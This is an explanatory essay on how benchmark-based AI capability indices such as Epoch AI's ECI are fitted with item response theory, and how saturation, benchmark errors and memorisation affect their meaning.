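# Capability indices built from benchmarks: whether they stay meaningful as tests saturate and harder ones are added

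## What a capability index is and how its tests become too easy

A capability index is a single number that summarises how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs across many tests, called benchmarks. Companies and researchers run each new model on dozens of benchmarks, and an index lets people rank the models and follow progress over the years. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a typical example, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 166 points on the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 162.

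Most benchmarks become too easy for the best models within a few years, and lately within months, so whoever maintains an index has to keep changing its tests. The index score may not keep the same meaning through those changes.

### Benchmarks, floors and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Mathematics benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice problems for an American high-school competition. FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

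Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest scores it can give. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, so the test can compare only the models in between. The floor can be above 0%, since guessing among four options yields 25%, and the practical ceiling can be below 100%, because some benchmarks contain errors.

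The rows below come from data that Epoch AI published on models up to September 2025. A dash means the data contain no score.

| Model | Release | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 126 | 91% | 7% | – |
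| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134 | – | 32% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | August 2025 | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

The small and large Llama 2 models are 53 percentage points apart on GSM8K, but the benchmark barely distinguishes models that score above 90%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 92%, although their ECI scores are 120 and 126. Scores of 0% can also hide differences. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both scored 0% on FrontierMath, but on the OTIS problems Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 4% and Mistral Medium 3 scored 32%.

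### How fast tests saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturated and informative tests often appear in the same announcement. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, collected the scores that developers reported in December 2025. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, two versions of GPT-5.2 and two of Gemini 3 all scored between 91.9% and 93.8%. On ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles, the same four ranged from 31.1% to 54.2%.

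Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Three recent tests, all designed to be hard for AI models, saturated in a year or less.

The first is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, fifty problems at the level of research mathematics. In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*); most leading models scored 0%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, then a record (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch had declared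 the tier saturated (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

The test changed somewhat between the first and last scores in this series. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private problems and two public ones. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the amount of text a model may process per problem tenfold. The corrections cannot explain much of the rise. Even if o4-mini had solved all twelve corrected problems in addition to the three it did solve, it would have scored 15 of 41, or 37%, still far below 97.6%. The larger text allowance is harder to rule out as a cause. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, which gives reason for suspicion. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see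 and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

ARC-AGI-2 also became too easy, and in less time. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a public competition on it and that the top entry scored 24%. The commercial models in Buntz's comparison were already ahead of that in December 2025, scoring up to 54.2%. *Results*, the table kept by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. The next stage is tied scores, as on the test's predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, where ten entries in the same table, dated between June and November 2026, have exactly 98.5%.

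Listed scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, approached the maximum within weeks. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. The last score depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test. Under the standard harness, which is the same for every provider, GPT-6 scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The date a test becomes too easy can therefore depend on how the testers ran it.

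These striking cases may not be typical. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks, many of which appear repeatedly in developers' own reports. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. They call a benchmark saturated when the differences among the top models are within measurement noise and the scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. When only the noise condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

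Their measure starts from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divides it by the standard error (SE) of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, with SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions, and S runs from 0 (the top models' scores are clearly different) to 1 (their scores are indistinguishable). If the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and S is 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If the fifth-best model scored 82% instead, S would drop to about 0.01.

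The count of 29, nearly half of the benchmarks, is best read as a rough figure for how often the leading models are hard to tell apart. As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, the formula has no term for the distance to 100%, so five models bunched at 30% on a very hard test can get the same value as five bunched near the top. They also chose to use the square root of the number of questions, which treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100 and so increases both the noise and S. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

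It is less clear what slows saturation. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks younger than two years and 54.5% among those older than five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, although the formula partly guarantees this, since a larger n shrinks the noise. Benchmarks with private questions were not visibly less saturated, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the point. Benchmarks built by experts stayed unsaturated longer than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that had stayed unsaturated. That observation is now out of date. In the slides to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) already cite the first ARC-AGI as a case of stagnation that a breakthrough can resolve, and the identical 98.5% scores came soon after.

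### Two ways to make one number

If a single test is informative for only a year or two, nobody can use it to compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model. This is the main reason for combining benchmarks, and there are two quite different ways to do it.

The simpler kind of index is an average of every model's results on a chosen set of benchmarks, perhaps with weights. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* reported that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is of this kind, weights four categories equally. An average is easy to check and needs no theory of what capability is. But its scores depend on which tests are included, so replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one lowers every score even though no model has changed. Every model also has to be run on every test, which is awkward for old models that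 are no longer available.

The other way is to infer a latent capability, which nobody observes directly but which would explain the scores. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, which can cover both players and puzzles. Each model gets a number for its capability and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The ECI uses this method with 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Models need not have taken the same tests. The method also takes few resources because it reuses existing results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "Saturation-proof".

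Whether it deserves the word depends largely on the missing scores, shown as dashes in the table above. Old tests no longer separate the newest models, and the oldest models never took the new tests. In the data behind that table, no model has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Five models have scores on both GSM8K and the OTIS problems, but they score 82 to 92% on GSM8K, near its ceiling, and 1 to 7% on the OTIS problems, near the floor. The index includes other benchmarks that help connect old models to new ones, but the problem is general. Filling in the missing scores wouldn't help much. Llama 2-7B would presumably score 0% on FrontierMath and GPT-5 close to 100% on GSM8K, and neither result would show how far apart the two models are.

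### Four claims inside "meaningful"

People who cite an index assume different things about it, some much stronger than others. The weakest assumption is that it ranks models correctly, but even the ranking depends on the mix of tests. Lee reports that Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone but trails it on the full index.

Drawing a line through several years of scores also assumes that scores from different years are comparable. GPT-4 has 126 points and GPT-5 has 150, but the table has scores for both models on only one of its three benchmarks, where GPT-4 scored 1%.

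A stronger claim is that equal differences in the index mean equal gains in capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Comparing growth rates this way assumes that a point near 125 represents the same gain as a point near 150. Stretching or squeezing the upper part of the scale could make the speed-up grow or disappear without changing the order of the models.

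The last claim, and the one that matters to most users, is that the score predicts how a model will do on tasks outside the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it across the board, and that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work. An index could rank every model correctly on its own tests, keep the meaning of each score constant for a decade, and have points that represent equal gains in ability across the scale, yet still be a poor guide to whether a model can keep a company's accounts.

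## How one scale is fitted to scores from different tests

The ECI rests on a single formula, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from one number for the model and two for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it in this form:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. When capability equals difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%, and a more capable model scores higher. The slope a_b determines how quickly the score rises with capability.

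Because tests differ in difficulty, a model with a single capability value can score very differently on them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has a capability of 142 points. It scored 78% on the OTIS problems and 19% on FrontierMath. The formula accounts for this if the difficulty of the OTIS problems is below 142 and the difficulty of FrontierMath is above 142.

Epoch shows what the slope does by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

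| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring device. In this comparison, the difficulty is the capability level at which the device is most sensitive, and the slope determines how wide a range it covers.

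A steep benchmark separates similar models well but saturates sooner. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

### Comparing models that share no test

Anyone who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can also use the formula in reverse, to get a capability from a score p:

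C = D + logit(p) / a, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%. The logit of 0.59 is 0.364, and dividing it by 0.08 gives 4.5, so the model's capability is about 150. Another model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. The logit of 0.25 is −1.099, and dividing it by 0.21 gives −5.2, so its capability is about 140. The models are about ten points apart, although they have no test in common. This gap can't be calculated from the raw percentages alone, because a model at 140 would be expected to score 39% on WeirdML, not 25%.

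A real model has several scores, and they rarely imply the same capability. If a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 60% on ARC-AGI, the WeirdML score implies a capability of 150 and the ARC-AGI score implies 147.3. The value that minimises the squared errors of the two predictions is about 147.7, much closer to the ARC-AGI estimate because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. Moving the capability estimate by one point changes the predicted ARC-AGI score by more than twice as much as the predicted WeirdML score, so the same error in capability produces a larger error on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says more loosely that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal.

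The example takes the difficulties and slopes as known, but nobody can measure them directly. Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities, using models that have taken several tests. If the same models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the fit gives the first benchmark a higher difficulty. Comparing two models that have no test in common therefore depends on other models whose scores link their tests.

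### Setting a zero and a unit

Even a complete set of scores would not determine the numbers on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, describes two reasons.

The scale has no natural zero, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

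The formula also multiplies this difference by the slope, so doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. For a model at 150 on WeirdML, the product is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368 on the original scale and 0.04 × 9.2 = 0.368 on the doubled one, so the predicted score is 59% on both. The scale therefore has no natural unit either. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, meaning that different sets of parameters fit the data equally well and we cannot tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

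To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions about ambiguous sentences, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65.

The published index instead uses its two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as anchors. If c is a model's capability on the raw scale, the conversion is:

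ECI = 130 + 20 (c − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT5 − c_Sonnet)

With the values from the paper, one raw unit equals 20 / 0.84, or about 24 ECI points. GPT-4, with a raw capability of 1.60, gets 125 points, and OpenAI's o3, with 2.51, gets about 147. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed them at 126 and 147, based on a fit to many more scores. WinoGrande's difficulty of 0 becomes about 87, and its slope must be divided by the same 24, going from 1 to 0.042 per ECI point.

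An ECI score by itself is therefore arbitrary, as Epoch acknowledges. A model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80, because a different choice of zero would change the ratio. Changing the anchors does not, however, change the ratio between two score differences. For example, Ho and colleagues note that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4, which is true in both raw units and ECI points.

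The anchors can change. When the index started, Epoch AI set GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort to 150 points and planned to keep it roughly there. The index now has a single GPT-5 entry that combines results from several settings, and Epoch AI says it may revisit both anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive. Because GPT-5's score is fixed at 150, new evidence that it is better or worse than it seemed changes other models' scores instead.

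### The original fit by least squares

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. They had to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The anchor fixed two of these values, which left 253 unknowns, or about one for every five scores.

The procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard optimisation program computes the predicted scores, squares their differences from the actual scores and adds up the squares. It then adjusts all the parameters together until it can no longer reduce the total. This takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues also added a penalty for large parameter values (regularisation). Without it, a model with perfect scores on all its tests would have no finite best estimate, because a higher capability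 would bring the predictions a little closer to 100%.

When they used a different benchmark as the anchor, the estimated capabilities changed only slightly. Without the penalty, changing the anchor should only relabel the scale, so these small changes probably come from the penalty. Requiring fewer scores per model also left most estimates similar, but it produced more outliers whose capability looked implausibly high or low.

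Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% as an alternative to the S-shaped curve. They compared the two by cross-validation, fitting each to part of the scores and predicting the rest. Both typically missed the held-out scores by about 10 percentage points, so the available data give little reason to prefer either shape. The choice still matters at the top of a benchmark, because a more capable model always has a slightly higher expected score on the S-shaped curve, while every model beyond a certain capability gets exactly 100% on the straight line.

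### The switch to a Bayesian fit

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best value. The staff page of Alexander Barry, who heads Epoch AI's Capabilities Tracking team, lists a report on the change by Emilia Álvarez and Barry, dated 4 November 2026. The index data that Epoch AI analysed on 1 September still used 500 bootstrap samples, which are repeated fits to resampled data, so the switch came between those dates, most likely at the time of the report.

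The formula is the same, but Epoch has changed how it finds the parameters and treats noise. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, which describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the scores. Epoch's prior treats all capabilities and difficulties from −50 to 50 on the raw scale as equally likely. For the slopes, Epoch uses all benchmarks together to estimate how much they tend to vary. This helps when a new benchmark has few scores, because the slopes of the other benchmarks inform the estimate of its own.

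Epoch now fixes the raw scale by requiring all the benchmarks' difficulties to add up to 0 and all their slopes to multiply to 1, whereas it previously relied on one benchmark. Adding a very hard benchmark therefore shifts the zero point of the raw scale, but that shift doesn't affect ECI scores, because the conversion to ECI points uses only the distances between models.

The fit normally produces 4,000 draws, each a complete set of plausible values for all models and benchmarks. Epoch converts each draw to ECI points separately, holding both anchors at their fixed values, and publishes each model's average across the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws. The two anchors have no interval, although Epoch knows their abilities no more precisely than those of other models. The uncertainty about the anchors is included in the other models' intervals,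 which describe their positions relative to the anchors.

Epoch says on the staff page that it switched to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. In the September data, from before the switch, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The intervals overlap almost completely, but that doesn't show how likely it is that Fable 5 is ahead, because the errors in the two estimates may be correlated. With draws that contain both models, one can count how often Fable 5 has the higher value.

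The treatment of noise is the more technical change. Least squares gives an error of five percentage points the same weight wherever it occurs. In the Bayesian fit, scores vary around the predicted score μ with this standard deviation:

SD = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the noise level of benchmark b, which is estimated as part of the fit. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A five-point shortfall is half a standard deviation when the predicted score is 50% and about one and a half when it is 97%, so it influences the fit more at the higher score. This makes sense if the noise comes from luck on individual questions, which matters less when a model solves nearly all of them. It makes less sense if the noise comes from errors in the answer key, which can lower even a perfect model's score by several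 points.

Epoch models the full distribution of scores with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are μν and (1 − μ)ν, with ν = (1 − 4σ_b²) / (4σ_b²). At a noise level σ_b of 0.1, ν is 24. The distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999.

### Which scores enter the fit

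The index has grown considerably since the paper. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which Epoch generates from the settings of the fit, listed 59 benchmarks, compared with 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview*, and reported scores for 264 models. The scores come from Epoch's own tests, public leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, the models' developers.

Epoch adjusts some of these scores before the fit, because the formula assumes that a benchmark runs from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, Epoch rescales the results so that the 25% expected from guessing becomes 0%. A model that scores 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, enters the fit with 50%.

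Known errors in a test need a similar correction at the top of the score range. Epoch puts the error rate of the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so it treats 60% as the maximum score on that version. GPT-5.4 Pro's record of 38% is therefore rescaled to 63%. If a model has also been tested on the corrected version, Epoch uses only the new score.

A model often has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort. Epoch uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The best setting may differ between benchmarks, so a published ECI may reflect a combination of settings that nobody would use for a single task.

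Finally, Epoch AI leaves out models with too little data. The original paper required at least four scores, and so did the index in September 2026. Under the Bayesian method, Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, but it uses all the scores of any model that qualifies. A model with twenty scores, all above 95%, would have qualified under the old rule but does not under the new one. The new rule excludes models whose scores give little information about where they belong on the scale. Epoch can therefore rate a new leading model only if at least four of the index's benchmarks are still hard enough for that model, so the index depends on a steady supply of new tests.

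### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

Epoch describes its method as item response theory (IRT), the statistics that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is standard in that field, where it gives the probability that a student answers a single question correctly, with D as the question's difficulty and a as its slope. The ECI instead applies the formula to averages over whole benchmarks. For example, MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, has about 16,000 questions, and all of a model's answers enter the index as one percentage.

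Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions are not available for many benchmarks. This let them combine more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier applications of IRT to language models.

Fitting only a benchmark's average score loses information about its individual questions. Suppose half of a test's questions have a difficulty of 120 and the other half 160, all with a slope of 0.3. A model at 130 would solve nearly all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones, for a score of 48%. A model at 150 would score only 52%. The average stays almost flat over these 20 ECI points and rises quickly on either side, so it does not follow a single S-shaped curve. A tester with the individual answers would see the two groups of questions, but a fit to the average has only one difficulty and one slope to describe the test. Real benchmarks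 usually have a more even mix of difficulties, so a wide spread mostly shows up as a shallow slope.

An average also doesn't show how many questions it was calculated from. At a score of 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a test with 48 questions and 0.4 points on one with 16,000. Least squares treats both scores as equally reliable. The Bayesian fit can partly correct for this because it estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and gives noisy ones less weight.

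Ho and colleagues also point out that if someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters both, the benchmark counts roughly twice, although the questions and answers are unchanged. The Bayesian fit does not correct this, because it treats the two halves as separate evidence about a model's capability. An analysis of individual questions would give the same result with or without the split.

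Epoch's list counts some related tests separately: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. The list has no tests artificially split in half, but a kind of task can still gain influence on the index just because developers keep publishing new versions of its tests.

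## What a score tells once a test is nearly solved

A score near the top of a benchmark gives a much less precise estimate of a model's capability than a score in the middle, because the S-shaped curve relating capability to score flattens towards its ends. On ARC-AGI, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points for a model at 50%, but by only about 1 percentage point for a model at 95%. A one-percentage-point error in the score therefore shifts the capability estimate by about 0.2 ECI points at 50% and about 1 ECI point at 95%.

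In general, the curve's steepness at a score p is a·p(1 − p), where a is the benchmark's slope. Dividing the noise in the score by this steepness gives the uncertainty in capability:

SE(C) ≈ SE(p) / (a·p(1 − p))

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. If the noise is the same at both scores, the capability estimate is about 5.3 times as uncertain at 95%.

The noise is probably smaller near the ends of the curve, where scores tend to scatter less than in the middle. Epoch AI now assumes noise proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The smaller noise offsets part of the flattening, so the uncertainty at 95% is only 2.3 times that at 50%. The table gives the uncertainty under each assumption, relative to that at a score of 50%.

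| Score | Constant noise | Noise that shrinks, as Epoch assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 25 | 5.0 |

A score on FrontierMath Tier 4 gives a less precise estimate of capability when the test is nearly solved. In a fit with Epoch's public code and constant noise, a score of 50% implies a capability of 161.6 ± 0.75 ECI points, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The slope is about 0.2 and the noise is about 4 percentage points.

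With noise of ± 4 points, a model that scored 95% might have an expected score of 91% or 99%, which would put its capability at about 173 or 184. A score of 100% would set no upper limit. A nearly perfect score is therefore decent evidence that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but poor evidence of how much more capable it might be.

### Small differences near the top

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI, going from 95% to 97% raises the capability estimate by 2.5 ECI points. On one with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, the same gain raises it by 6.6 points, or almost half a year of progress at the recent pace of the best models. Going from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by only 0.4 points on the first benchmark and 1.0 on the second.

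A single question can matter a lot on a short test that is nearly solved. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. One more mistake would lower the capability implied by this test by about 3.5 points, compared with about half a point for a model in the middle of the range.

The index itself fluctuates less because it combines many tests. Each score's influence is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its uncertainty, so a nearly solved test still adds a little information. Under Epoch's noise assumption, a score of 95% has about a fifth of the weight of a score of 50% on the same benchmark. If the noise is the same at every score, the 95% score has only 1/28 of the weight.

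So far this section has considered only random noise around the curve, but a model can also be unusually good at one kind of task. Astra's score of 97.6% on Tier 4 would imply a capability of about 180 on the curve above. Its published ECI is 166, and for that ECI the curve predicts a score of about 71%. Four points of noise can't explain that gap. Refitting the curve with Astra included would change it somewhat, but the more natural explanation is that Astra is better at hard mathematics than at other tasks. This fits Lee's finding that Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

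### Broken questions create a false ceiling

If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. The formula converts this score into a finite capability, as it would any other 95%. That capability is 14 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.21, and 37 points above if the slope is 0.08. A more capable model would get the same score.

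The same 5% also affects weaker models, but less. The following figures assume a slope of 0.21 and no credit for broken questions.

| Score with a correct key | Score with 5% broken | Capability underestimated by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.5 ECI points |
| 90% | 85.5% | 2.0 ECI points |
| 99% | 94.05% | 8.7 ECI points |

Epoch corrects for broken questions by rescaling the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. This works well if the share of broken questions is known, but near the ceiling the result is very sensitive to errors in that share. A model that scores 94% has a rescaled score of 98.9% if 5% of the questions are broken, and 96.9% if 3% are. With a slope of 0.21, this difference changes the capability estimate by more than 5 points. If 7% are broken, the rescaled score exceeds 100%, which means the model got credit on some of the broken questions.

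SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to find a test's real ceiling. For each of its 500 software problems, taken from public code repositories, a model reads a description and changes the code, then passes if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem from an older benchmark to remove faulty ones. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow rise.

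OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description.

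Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The record of 80.9% would then be 97% of that maximum, leaving 2.7 points to gain instead of the apparent 19.1.

As models improve, broken questions also make up more of their remaining failures. Suppose 16% of the questions are broken and a model fails all of them. If it solves half of the sound questions, broken ones account for about 28% of its failures. If it solves 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to about two thirds, so most of its failures reflect flaws in the test rather than limits of the model.

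Models can exceed the 83.6% ceiling, however. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. A model trained on the answers can therefore pass a broken test that rejects correct code from other models. Above some score, higher results on SWE-bench Verified may reflect memorization more than programming ability, and rescaling by a fixed error rate cannot correct this.

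OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. That advice did not last, because a later OpenAI audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, according to NeuronFeed.

Expert-written mathematics problems have had errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June after a human review, addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tiers 1–3, systems-analysis.ru counts 123 corrected problems and five removed ones. Another 19 were corrected or removed in Tier 4, bringing the total to 147 of the original 350.

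Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The formula may explain why such a large error rate could do little damage to comparisons while scores were low. Suppose 40% of a test is broken and its slope is 0.2. A model that would have scored 10% on a sound test scores 6%, and its capability looks 2.8 points too low. One that would have scored 20% scores 12% and looks 3.0 points too low. Because these errors are almost equal, the fit can absorb them by raising the benchmark's difficulty, which hardly changes the distance between the models. The error grows to about 10 points for a model that would have scored 90%. A perfect model would score 60%, which would put its capability only two points above the benchmark's apparent difficulty.

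An index can therefore use a flawed test for some time without much harm, as long as all the models do badly on it. The flaws begin to distort the scale when the best models approach the false ceiling they create, which is also when people start looking for the flaws.

### Whether saturation makes the newest models hardest to measure

The precision formula suggests that capability estimates should be least certain for the most capable models, because their scores are closest to the tests' ceilings. But these models also tend to take more tests, which makes their estimates more certain. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to determine empirically which effect is larger, as part of a study of a different question.

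Zhu needed a measure of quality to find how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant, so he fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks had enough scores from models released before and after July 2024 to connect the two periods. He estimated their difficulties and slopes first and then held them fixed while he added everything else, so that new benchmarks with few scores could not distort the link.

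Zhu's estimates were most precise for the leading models, although he had expected saturation to make them the least precise. The median standard error was 0.187 on his scale for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. It was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026. Zhu's explanation is that developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. Accounting for the number of scores per model raised the share of the variation in standard errors that he could explain from 13% to 69%.

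The importance of coverage is plausible, but this result cannot show that saturation does little harm. Zhu's statistical model rules out a loss of precision near the ceiling from the start. It assumes constant noise on the logit scale rather than in the score itself:

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + ε

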